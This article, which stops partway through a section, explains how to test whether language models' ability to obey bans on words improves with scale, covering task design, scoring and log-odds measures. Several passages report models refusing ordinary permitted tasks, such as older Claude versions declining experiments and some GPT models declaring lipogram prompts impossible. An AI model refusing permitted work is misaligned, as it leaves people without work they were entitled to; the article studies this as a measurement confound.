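# Inhibitory Control in Language Models: Does It Improve with Scale, and How to Test Whether It Is Emergent

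## What inhibitory control and emergence mean for language models

In psychology, inhibitory control means holding back a dominant response or ignoring something that interferes with the right one. A language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) needs something similar when an instruction forbids an output it would otherwise probably give. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and adds that the answer must not contain the word "Paris". Models fairly often answer "Paris" anyway, although they could reply "the city on the Seine" or admit that the question has no good answer without the word.

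Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts of this kind, sixteen times each, always forbidding the expected one-word answer. When the model had less than a 20% chance of giving that word without the prohibition, the word appeared in 5% of replies. When the chance was 80% or more, it appeared in 44%, so the prohibition had a large effect but still often failed.

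Testing one model of one size can't show whether inhibitory control improves with scale, or whether any improvement is sudden enough to be called "emergent". Both "inhibition" and "emergence" also had other uses before anyone applied them to language models.

### Inhibition in people

Psychologists use "inhibition" for several things that may have little to do with one another. Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, gave 220 students a battery of tasks meant to measure three of them. Some tasks required suppressing a dominant response. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word appears in instead of reading the word, which is hard when the word "blue" appears in red. Other tasks required ignoring distractions. In the flanker task, people identify the middle letter in a row while the letters around it call for a different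 answer. The rest tested whether people could keep out memories that were no longer relevant. Students who were good at suppressing dominant responses tended to be good at ignoring distractions too, but neither skill was related to performance on the memory tasks. Friedman and Miyake concluded that psychologists had overextended the term "inhibition".

Telling a model not to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is similar to the Stroop task, since the answer to avoid is the dominant one. A model that keeps using a delivery address the user corrected ten messages ago has a different problem, because the answer to avoid is outdated rather than dominant. There is no reason to assume that progress on one problem brings progress on the other.

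Friedman and Miyake also distinguish "interference", which describes an effect, from "inhibition", which suggests a mechanism behind it. For a language model, it is safer to define "inhibitory control" by behaviour, as not producing the forbidden output, whatever the cause. They also warn that no task measures only inhibition. A model can break a prohibition because it misread the instruction, so a test needs control trials or comprehension checks to rule that out.

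The best-known experiments on prohibition concern thoughts. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. They did so more than once a minute. Each student also spent five minutes deliberately thinking of the bear, half of them before the suppression task and half after it. Those who had already tried to suppress the thought reported it about 22 times in that period, compared with about 16 times for those who had not.

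In a second experiment, Wegner and colleagues told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. This did not reliably prevent thoughts of the bear, but it reduced the later surge to 21 reports, compared with 34 after ordinary suppression and 15 with no prior suppression. The ordinary-suppression group had also reported more bears during the ban itself, and Wegner and colleagues allow that these students may just have been more willing to report things. Their explanation is that "not a white bear" gives people nothing in particular to think about, so their attention wanders around the room and everything they notice becomes faintly associated with the bear. According to Simply Psychology's *Ironic Process Theory*, Wegner later proposed two processes, a deliberate search for distractions and an automatic check for the unwanted thought, which has to bring the thought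 to mind in order to look for it.

Suppression sometimes works in people. *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Inhibitory Control of Thought* (Anderson, Crespo-Garcia and Subbulakshmi, 2024) reviews two decades of experiments in which people learn pairs of items, then see the first item of a pair and try to keep its partner out of mind. Afterwards they often remember the suppressed partners worse than partners they neither rehearsed nor suppressed. Because suppression works in some human experiments and backfires in others, the human evidence gives no default prediction for a language model.

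Some features of human inhibitory control tests, such as timing, don't apply to a program that produces text. In a go/no-go task, a person must press a key for most signals and hold still for a few, with a finger ready to move and very little time to respond. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with people on such tasks, leaves out the timing and the movement in its text versions.

A prohibition normally names the thing it forbids, and this does apply to language models. The word "Paris" in the instruction becomes part of the text from which the model works out its next word, so it can act as a cue. In Rana's data, the instruction made the forbidden word *more* likely in 27% of failures and in 13% of successes. Wegner's result was somewhat different. His students thought of the bear less under the ban than when the experimenter invited them to think of it, and the surge came only after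 the ban ended. Nobody measured how often they would have thought of the bear with no instruction, but the equivalent baseline is easy to measure in a language model.

### Suppression in a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, notes that a trained network is in theory deterministic and that developers add randomness to the draw through settings such as "temperature". The same prompt can therefore produce "Paris" on one run and something else on the next, even though the probability of "Paris" is the same both times.

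Suppression, in such a system, means that a prohibition lowers the probability of an output that would otherwise be likely. Measuring it takes two numbers: the baseline probability P0, which is the probability of the output when nothing forbids it, and P1, the probability of the same output under the prohibition. The suppression strength is the difference between them in log-odds:

suppression strength = logit(P0) − logit(P1), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

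If a prohibition lowers a word's probability from 90% to 50%, the word's odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, a drop of 2.2 in log-odds. Lowering another word's probability from 5% to about 0.6% also divides its odds by nine, so the strength is again 2.2, even though the probability falls by forty percentage points in the first case and by less than five in the second. A strength of zero means the prohibition had no effect, and a negative strength means it made the word more likely.

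Several other things look like suppression from the outside. A model that never learned the capital of France will hardly ever break a ban on "Paris", and its clean record is no evidence of control. (Its P0 will be low, which is one reason to measure P0.)

A developer can also block a word with software outside the network, either by setting a token's probability to zero just before sampling or by scanning finished replies and discarding any that contain the word. Rana recommends such a filter where a slip would be dangerous. Both methods work as well on a tiny model as on a giant one, because the software removes "Paris" even if the network still gives it a high probability.

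Developers train chatbots to refuse requests such as those for bomb-making instructions, even when nothing in the prompt forbids an answer. This training makes refusal the most likely reply, so P0 is low and the model has little to hold back. How readily a model refuses also depends on choices unrelated to its size. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) compared released versions of Anthropic's Claude with variants that Anthropic built on the same underlying networks but trained to avoid refusals. Some older released versions were reluctant to take part in the experiments, and their non-refusing counterparts did better.

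Lindsey's experiments also show why inhibitory control has to be defined by a model's outputs. In one experiment, Lindsey told models to write a given sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and recorded their internal activity. The trace of the word was weaker than when the models were told to think about it, but it was still above baseline in every model tested, including the weaker ones. A model can therefore represent a word internally without writing it, which counts as success if the instruction prohibits only writing the word.

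### What "larger" refers to

The "scale" of a language model can mean its number of parameters, its training compute, or the amount of data it was trained on. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, which training sets. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). These measures do not always increase together. For example, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher model but took a similar amount of compute to train.

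Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and has no special tendency to obey instructions in it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share architecture, data and training recipe and differ mainly in size. In the name of Rana's model, "Qwen2.5" is the family, "7B" means seven billion parameters, and "Instruct" marks the post-trained version.

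### Emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), this was the first definition specifically for language models and is the one academic papers use most. Performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply on the same test at 68 billion.

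Wei and colleagues add that such abilities "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. They infer unpredictability from sudden appearance, but one can occur without the other.

A jump in performance can be sudden and still predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Success would rise sharply at that depth, but anyone who had worked out the minimum would know beforehand where the rise would occur. A gradual change can also be surprising. Failures might fall by a few points with each larger model and then slowly rise again. That curve has no jump, but a prediction based on the trend in the small models would be wrong.

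*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) raises the question of what "cannot be predicted" is supposed to mean in the first place. It plainly depends on the method. A straight line through the failure rates of three small models may miss a drop that a closer look at their probabilities would have caught. (Wei and colleagues themselves warn that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise steady improvement as a jump.)

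Havlík uses "emergent" to describe an ability that belongs to the network as a whole and that nobody can derive from the behaviour of its individual neurons. This may well be true of abilities in language models, but it seems equally true of a small network's ability to recognise cats. Emergence in this sense therefore cannot distinguish a sudden improvement with size from a slow one or from none, whereas the definition from Wei and colleagues can at least be tested.

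The definition of emergence has to be adapted for prohibitions. "Near chance" makes sense for a multiple-choice exam, where guessing earns a known score, but a ban on a word has no guessing rate. The natural equivalent of an absent ability is a suppression strength of zero, meaning the prohibition doesn't change the odds of the model using the word.

Wei and colleagues stress that the critical scale is not a fixed property of an ability. Their list of emergent abilities includes instruction following. In the work they cite, fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only at 68 billion, although another group soon achieved the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. Rana's model has 7 billion parameters, and it kept the forbidden word out of more than half of its replies even in the hardest cases. A finding that suppression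 "appears at 30 billion parameters" would describe one generation of models and how their developers trained them.

### Four shapes a curve can take

Suppose a researcher takes four models from one family and records the failure rate of each, meaning the share of replies that contain the forbidden word. With invented numbers, the results could look like any of these:

| Pattern | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
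|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Gradual improvement | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Threshold | 60% | 61% | 59% | 15% |
| Non-monotonic | 40% | 55% | 65% | 30% |

Gradual improvement would mean that larger models have better inhibitory control, but not that it is emergent. Only the threshold row describes a possible case of emergence, and even that would not count if the drop was predictable from some measurement on the three smaller models.

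Up to 16 billion parameters, the threshold row is identical to the row with no change, so a researcher who stopped there could not tell them apart. Something similar happened with Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance even at its largest size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a redesign. Prohibitions add another ambiguity, because a flat row can hide an increase in suppression. If larger models are more confident that the answer is "Paris", their P0 is higher, and they need more suppression to keep failures at 60%.

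Non-monotonic curves change direction. Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as scale increases, and U-shaped scaling means that it gets worse and then recovers at larger scale. (The U is upside down when the curve shows failure rates.) In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report an irregular, non-monotonic pattern across nine open models, though the models came from different families. In the invented row above, researchers who tested only the three smaller models would find inverse scaling, and those who tested only the two larger ones would find that failures fall by more than half.

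## Choosing a task that requires suppression, and scoring it

A test of suppression needs a task with a dominant response, so that the model has something to suppress. If a prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy and bans the word "violin", the essay will nearly always comply, even if the ban has no effect on the model. The researcher also needs to know what other skills the task requires, because a model can also fail if it lacks those skills.

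| Task | Example | Is there a dominant response? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an incidental word | Write about renewable energy without "violin" | Rarely | Very little |
| Banning the obvious answer | Name the capital of France without "Paris" | Yes, if the model knows the answer | Another way to answer |
| Lipogram | Write about renewable energy without the letter "k" | At some words but not others | Spelling and a wide vocabulary |
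| Stroop-type conflict | The word "red" carries the label "blue"; give the label | Unclear | Keeping the two colours apart |
| Withholding a response | Write PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD for any other | Only if earlier trials made PRESS likely | Applying the rule |
| Overriding a memorised continuation | Give a famous proverb a new ending | Yes, if the model has memorised it | An ending that fits the instruction |

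### Where the dominant response comes from

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing prompts with one to twelve constraints from a pool of 36, and checked each constraint with a program. When the only constraint was a ban on one word, the models complied 98% of the time. Vasileva did not measure how often they would have used the word without the ban, so many of those successes may have required no suppression. A score of 98% also leaves almost no room for a larger model to do better.

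Choosing words that a model is more likely to use helps with both problems. In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using five related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) found that two models used at least one of these related words in two thirds to three quarters of their descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the rule.

For one-word answers, Rana found the tempting word by having a second language model answer each question without seeing the intended answer, and kept the question only if the model's answer matched the intended one. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had less than a 20% chance of giving the intended word on 1,004 of the 2,500 questions. Rana kept these to cover the whole range of probabilities. They also show that the answer one model gives may not be dominant in another, so anyone comparing model sizes has to check that the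 answer is dominant in every model.

A lipogram is a text that avoids a chosen letter. Vasileva's models managed one only 47% of the time when it was the sole constraint. Some of the difficulty is surely suppression, since common words containing the letter keep coming up. But the model also has to know the spelling of every word it uses, which is not obvious from tokens, and it can slip on any word. With partial credit for near misses, the average lipogram score across all the prompts was about 49 points higher than the pass rate, close to 100%. A typical failure was a small slip in an otherwise compliant text.

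The Stroop task works on people because reading is automatic for them. *CogBattery* replaces the ink colour with a written label, so the model has to pick between two colour words. It isn't clear why the model should favour the word over the label. Models often answer with the word, but they could be mixing up the two pieces of text. Reversing the instruction, so that the model has to give the word and ignore the label, would help to separate these explanations. If the word is dominant, most errors should disappear in the reversed version, whereas a model that confuses the two should make errors in both versions.

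In the text version of go/no-go, the model writes WITHHOLD instead of staying silent, so the task mostly tests whether it can apply a rule. But earlier trials remain visible in the prompt, and after a long run of PRESS, the most likely next word may well be another PRESS. Any dominant response in this task probably comes from that run.

Memorised text can give the model a strong response to suppress, because training has made a single continuation very likely. The instruction can also describe the new ending without naming the old one, whereas an instruction not to say "Paris" cues the word it bans. Tasks that use memorised continuations or obvious answers are therefore the best ones to start with. Lipograms are harder to interpret because they also test spelling.

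### Why small models can fail for other reasons

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability they want to measure. A child may know the answer and still fail because the question is confusing, or because answering requires holding back another response. The need for inhibition is therefore often a task demand in tests on children, but when inhibition is the ability being measured, every other source of difficulty is a task demand.

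Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands affect smaller models more. They tested each ability in two ways on 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, one method read off the probability the model gave to the last word of a passage, and the other put the passage inside a prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, but the second method also requires it to understand a question. They tested grammar in a similar way. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose from a fixed set.

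The more demanding method generally gave worse results, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. This interaction was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), number puzzles (p = 0.009) and, barely, grammar (p = 0.046), although in the Pythia family the gap mostly did not change with model size. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods showed its abilities earlier.

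The size at which an ability appears depends partly on the test. If a prohibition comes in a complicated prompt, failure rates could fall with size because larger models understand the prompt better. A sudden drop in failure rates could mark the size at which models begin to understand the prompt.

The trick questions were the one area without a significant interaction, and they also come closest to testing suppression. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the coat's price. The tempting answer is $3 and the right one is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Smaller models slightly preferred the right answers to the tempting ones, but mostly favoured answers that were neither. This is not good evidence that smaller models have better inhibitory control, because they showed no sign of a dominant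 response to inhibit.

Following a prohibition also takes abilities other than suppression. A small base model may not treat "do not use the word" as an instruction. Even large models can fail to keep to the required format. Vasileva told 15 models to put their final text between answer tags, and three of them left the tags out of more than a quarter of their replies. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole reply, including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, with no change to the model.

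Avoiding a banned word also depends on vocabulary. To avoid "Paris", a model has to know that the city lies on the Seine, or that the Romans called it Lutetia. Rana's prompts make this harder by also requiring an answer of exactly one English word, which rules out "the city on the Seine". The model has to break the ban, break the format or find another word, and a few of the failures may reflect this conflict rather than weak suppression. Including two or three permitted answers in the prompt would remove the need to invent one, but Hu and Frank caution that the choice of options can introduce distortions of its own.

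### Checking that the model understood

A comprehension check is a control trial that a model should pass if it understands the task, whether or not it can suppress anything. For a word ban, the natural check is the matching permissive instruction, "use X". But a model asked for the capital of France and told to use the word "Paris" will pass without reading the instruction. The check is only informative for a word the model would not otherwise have used, such as "violin", and the ban is only a test of suppression for a word it would have used. Running both instructions with both words gives four trials, and different problems produce different results:

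| What the model does | Use "Paris" | Don't use "Paris" | Use "violin" | Don't use "violin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Misses the "not" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Understands but cannot suppress | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Understands and suppresses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Three of these four models fail the ban on "Paris", but only one has a problem with suppression. Real models will show a mixture of these behaviors, so the test has to compare rates over many questions.

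Failures in the last column may look far-fetched, but Rana recorded something similar on 62 questions. The model had less than a 20% chance of giving the word when nothing forbade it, yet gave that very word as its most likely answer once the ban named it. (Missing the "not" would explain this, and so would the word acting as a cue.)

Existing benchmarks contain both instructions, to use a word and to avoid one, but don't pair them. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, include "use given keywords" and "avoid given keywords" among 21 constraints for texts such as marketing emails, but they draw the constraints separately instead of giving the same prompt once with each. In Vasileva's data, models included a list of required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, as often as they left out a forbidden word. This fits the suspicion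 that banning an incidental word tests little beyond following a rule, though the required and forbidden words differed.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) illustrates the value of a permissive condition, in which the prompt mentions a concept without telling the model to suppress it. The experiments compared this condition with prompts that told the model to suppress the concept and prompts that left it out, and measured how much of the concept could be recovered from the model's internal activity. The concept was most recoverable after a plain mention, less so after an instruction to suppress it, and much less so when the prompt left it out. Without the plain mention for comparison, the instruction would seem to have backfired, because the concept was more recoverable than when it was left out. The comparison suggests instead that naming the concept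 made it more recoverable, and that the instruction to suppress it slightly reduced this effect.

A model can also pass a comprehension check with the wrong strategy. In a Stroop task, the usual check is a congruent trial, where the word "red" carries the label "red", and *CogBattery* uses accuracy on such trials as a minimum standard. A model that always reads the word would score 100% on them while misunderstanding the task. It would then get every conflicting trial wrong, and the errors would look like interference. Trials with neutral words expose this strategy, because a model that answers "table" when the label is "blue" has clearly reported the word instead of the label.

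Giving the same answer on every trial is another such strategy. A model that always writes WITHHOLD gets every no-go trial right, and only its errors on go trials show that it isn't exercising control. In a *CogBattery* memory task that required a yes-or-no judgement about each letter, 16 of the 54 models gave the same answer almost every time.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The simplest way to score a ban is to search the reply for the forbidden word. Rana counts only whole words and ignores capitalization, so "PARIS" is a violation but "Parisian" is not. Candussio and colleagues also told their models to avoid related forms, and they count those separately. Either rule is fine if it matches the instruction. "Parisian" and "the French capital" are allowed if the instruction bans only the word "Paris", but if it bans any reference to the city, both are violations that a search for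 the one word will miss.

If scoring only checks whether the forbidden word appears, an empty reply passes, and so does a wrong answer such as "London". Purpura and colleagues distinguish compliance from accuracy because a model can obey every rule about its output and still get the task wrong. A study of prohibitions needs both scores. Otherwise, a small model that answers at random will appear to have excellent control.

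Word searches can also be too strict. They count "I can't answer that without using the word 'Paris'" as a violation, although the reply correctly describes the ban. In an earlier round of Vasileva's benchmark, some models avoided the letter "j" in their answers but failed because they added a note saying so, which contained a "j". An audit of 55,962 recorded failures found 5,733 scoring problems, and notes of this kind caused 65% of them. They also accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's lipogram failures. Scoring only the text between the answer tags fixed the problem.

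Replies in the wrong format need a separate category. *CogBattery* counts an invalid reply on a no-go trial as a false alarm, meaning a failure to withhold. This can't have mattered much in that study, because the software restricted the format and 99.97% of all replies were technically valid. With free-form replies, the same rule would make a small model that failed to follow the format appear to have poor inhibitory control.

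### Lipogram failures with and without refusals

Vasileva sorted 5,267 lipogram failures by cause. In 4,022 of them, the model attempted the text and used the forbidden letter. In 989, it declared the task impossible, and the explanation contained the letter. In another 210, it restated the rule, as in "no letter 'k'", and the remaining 46 were artefacts of how the program handled capitals. The models differ enormously in how many of their failures were refusals, and setting the refusals aside changes the ranking (1 is the model with the fewest failures):

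| Model | All failures | Rank | Refusals | Other failures | Rank without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 1 | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 2 | 0 | 77 | 4 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 3 | 28 | 118 | 5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 189 | 4 | 1 | 188 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 5 | 56 | 148 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 288 | 6 | 1 | 287 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 409 | 7 | 0 | 409 | 9 |
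| Grok 4.1 | 427 | 8 | 0 | 427 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 9 | 397 | 34 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 456 | 10 | 0 | 456 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 465 | 11 | 10 | 455 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 485 | 12 | 0 | 485 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 13 | 443 | 50 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 14 | 0 | 511 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 15 | 3 | 625 | 15 |

These are counts rather than rates, but the models all received the same prompts. (Claude 4.7 Opus is missing about 9% of its replies, which flatters it a little.)

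GPT-5.2 moves from thirteenth place to third because 443 of its 493 failures were refusals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet drops from sixth to eighth with almost the same number of failures as before. Its 288 failures included 235 genuine attempts that used the forbidden letter and 52 restatements of the rule.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is the third-best model at avoiding a letter, because nobody knows how it would have done on the 443 texts it refused to write. If it had tried them all and failed, it would be back in thirteenth place. Most prompts combined the lipogram with other constraints, so it may have refused for another reason. The count also leaves out refusals whose explanation didn't contain the letter, because the program would have scored them as successes. Vasileva attributes the differences in refusal to post-training. If that is right, they are weak evidence of any model's ability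 to suppress.

Even the failures labelled genuine may not all be genuine. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 566, and in half of them the forbidden letter first appeared within the first 1% of the reply. Since this model often left out the answer tags, some of its "violations" are probably in its reasoning rather than its answer. The number of restatements is also uncertain, because Vasileva's description of the classifier gives 114 while the table of results gives 210.

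A drop in refusals can also look like a sudden improvement in inhibitory control. Total failures fell by 373, from 431 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 58 for GPT-5.5, and fewer refusals account for 347 of that drop. These are successive versions of a product rather than different sizes within one model family, but the same thing could happen within a family if only the largest model stopped refusing. The two Llama 3.1 models, which differ mainly in size, never refused, and the one with 405 billion parameters failed slightly more often than the one with 70 billion.

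A study can guard against this by calculating the failure rate twice, once excluding refusals and once counting them as failures. If larger models do better on both calculations, a change in how often they refuse can't explain the improvement.

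## Measuring suppression against what the model would have said

Failure rates can mislead even after a study has dealt with refusals. Larger models are often more certain of their answers, which gives them more to suppress, so they may break a ban more often even if the ban affects them more. A study can account for this by comparing P1, the probability of the banned answer under the ban, with P0, its probability without the ban. Different ways of making this comparison can rank the same two models differently.

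### Four measures of the same two models

Suppose that banning the answer "Paris" lowers a small model's chance of giving it from 30% to 10%, and a large model's chance from 90% to 30%.

| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | P1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Small |
| Difference | P0 − P1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Large |
| Ratio | P1 / P0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Neither |
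| Suppression strength | logit(P0) − logit(P1) | 1.35 | 3.04 | Large |

The large model says "Paris" despite the ban three times as often as the small one. The ban eliminates two thirds of the "Paris" answers in both models, but it divides the odds of "Paris" by about 4 in the small model and by 21 in the large one. A researcher could therefore use the same four probabilities to report that inhibitory control gets worse with size, stays the same or improves, depending on the measure.

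The measures conflict because they assume different things about what equal control looks like when P0 differs. The failure rate does not account for P0, so it compares control fairly only between models with the same P0. It is still the number a developer needs, because it measures how often users will see the forbidden word.

The difference weights every percentage point equally. A model with a P0 of 30% can score at most 30 points, even if it never breaks a ban, so this measure favours models with a high P0.

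The ratio suits a ban that works all or nothing. Suppose a model overlooks the ban in a third of its replies and obeys it perfectly in the rest. P1 will then be a third of P0, whether P0 is 30% or 90%, and the two models in the table have equal control. (Mann and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this measure, the difference in log-probability.)

Suppression strength suits a ban that lowers the word's score by a fixed amount. A language model computes a score x, also called a logit, for every token, and the odds of token i are

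odds(i) = e^(x_i) / (sum of e^(x_j) over all other tokens j)

Subtracting c from the token's score and leaving the other scores alone divides its odds by e^c. The log-odds therefore fall by exactly c, whatever P0 was.

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove this and use log-odds to measure suppression in Meta's Llama-2-chat models. They also point out that the other scales are insensitive at the extremes. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.2 in its score, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. If a ban undid this increase, the difference and ratio between the probabilities with and without the ban would hardly show it.

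They asked the models for a fact while forbidding the right answer, and compared this with prompts that forbade a different word. Converted to natural logarithms, the average suppression strength was 7.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.8 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 8.7 in the 70-billion-parameter model. These averages are poor evidence about scale, because the dataset includes only questions on which forbidding the right answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold.

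### How failures rise with P0 in one model

Rana's study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides data to check these assumptions. Its 2,500 questions included idioms missing their last word ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ..."), facts such as the chemical symbol for gold, everyday knowledge and invented sentences.

P0 in this study is the probability that the first word of the reply is the forbidden one. The model can write "Paris" with or without a leading space and with different capitalization, and each form may consist of different tokens. For each form, Rana multiplied the token probabilities together, then multiplied the result by the probability that the next token does not extend it into a longer word such as "Parisian". He added the results for all the forms to get P0. The first version of the paper counted overlapping forms separately, which could push the total above 1. The corrected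 version avoids this and checks P0 against sampled replies.

Rana fitted this curve to the 40,000 replies sampled under the ban:

failure rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve gives a failure rate of 17% at a P0 of 0.5 and 39% at a P0 of 0.9, though individual questions vary widely around it. If a larger model handled bans exactly as this one does, but had a P0 of 0.9 on questions where this one has 0.5, it would fail more than twice as often on those questions. A researcher who recorded only failures would conclude that the larger model had worse inhibitory control.

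The observed failure rates also allow a rough comparison of the ratio and suppression strength. The last two columns below take the midpoint of each band as P0. (They are blank for the lowest band, where the results would depend too much on where in the band the questions fall.)

| P0 | Questions | Failure rate | Approximate ratio | Approximate suppression strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | – | – |
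| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% | 0.49 | 2.4 |

The ratio has no clear trend, while suppression strength more than doubles. On average, this model behaves more as if the ban had no effect in a fairly constant share of replies than as if it lowered the word's score by a fixed amount. Other explanations could fit the same averages. For example, the model may avoid the banned word almost every time on some questions and almost never on others.

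This makes it risky to compare models by suppression strength alone. If strength rises with P0 within a single model, the large model's 3.04 in the invented example may be due only to its higher P0. The safest comparison uses questions on which both models have a similar P0. The model with the lower P1 then ranks higher on all four measures, so the choice of measure no longer affects the ranking. If there are too few such questions, a study should at least report P0 alongside whichever measure it uses.

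These results come from a single model, so they are not evidence about scale, but they show how strongly P0 can affect failures when size and training stay the same.

### What happens inside the model when a ban fails

For the internal analysis, Rana counted a question as a failure if the forbidden word was the model's most likely answer under the ban, which gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. Among questions with similar P0, the ban lowered the word's probability far less in failures than in successes. The gap was 67 percentage points on the 1,071 questions whose answer was a single token. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because a word needs a high P1 to be the most likely answer.

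In 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than ten percentage points, but not by enough. In another 33%, it lowered the probability by ten points or less, and in the remaining 27%, it raised the probability.

A transformer processes text in layers, and this model has 28, numbered 0 to 27. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention adds information from earlier in the prompt, and a feed-forward network adds the result of further processing at the same position. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the list after the last layer.

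Rana converted this running list into probabilities after each layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. The forbidden word became likely only in the late layers, where failures and successes also diverged. In layers 22 to 27, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's score in both groups, and in the last three layers attention lowered it. On questions with a P0 of at least 80%, the final feed-forward network added 12.4 to the score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, these contributions were nearly identical in the two groups.

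To test whether these layers cause the difference, Rana used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity in one run with activity from another. Rana took the residual stream at the position just before the answer from the run without the ban and put it into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27, so the late residual stream had been carrying the suppression. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had changed the residual stream in a way that made the forbidden word more likely.

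The result for failures may not be typical, though. Rana patched 125 failures, drawn equally from the five bands of P0, so only a fifth of them had a P0 of 80% or more, compared with 70% of all failures. The patched sample therefore contains unusually many cases in which the word became the most likely answer only after the ban named it.

Rana measured the effects of patching in probability, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that a modest change in scores can produce a jump in probability. The steep rise in the last two layers for the successes may be partly a result of measuring in probability. In experiments on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that switching between probabilities and differences in scores changed how much each part of the prompt appeared to matter.

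The model's attention to the forbidden word cannot explain why it failed to suppress that word. In the corrected version of Rana's paper, the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The first version reported this pattern only for failures, at 87.5%, and concluded that most failures happened because the instruction acted as a cue. Unlike the attention pattern, a rise in the word's probability under the ban was about twice as common in failures as in successes.

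### Separating the effect of the ban from the effect of naming the word

Comparing P0 with P1 mixes the effect of forbidding "Paris" with the effect of mentioning it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short context before a question and measured how the probabilities of possible answers changed. When the context was the single word "Promotion", the model became more likely to answer "Promotion" to a question about the colour of mangoes. Such irrelevant words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and mentioning them could multiply it by 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models they tested.

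Adding a neutral mention to the test separates the two effects:

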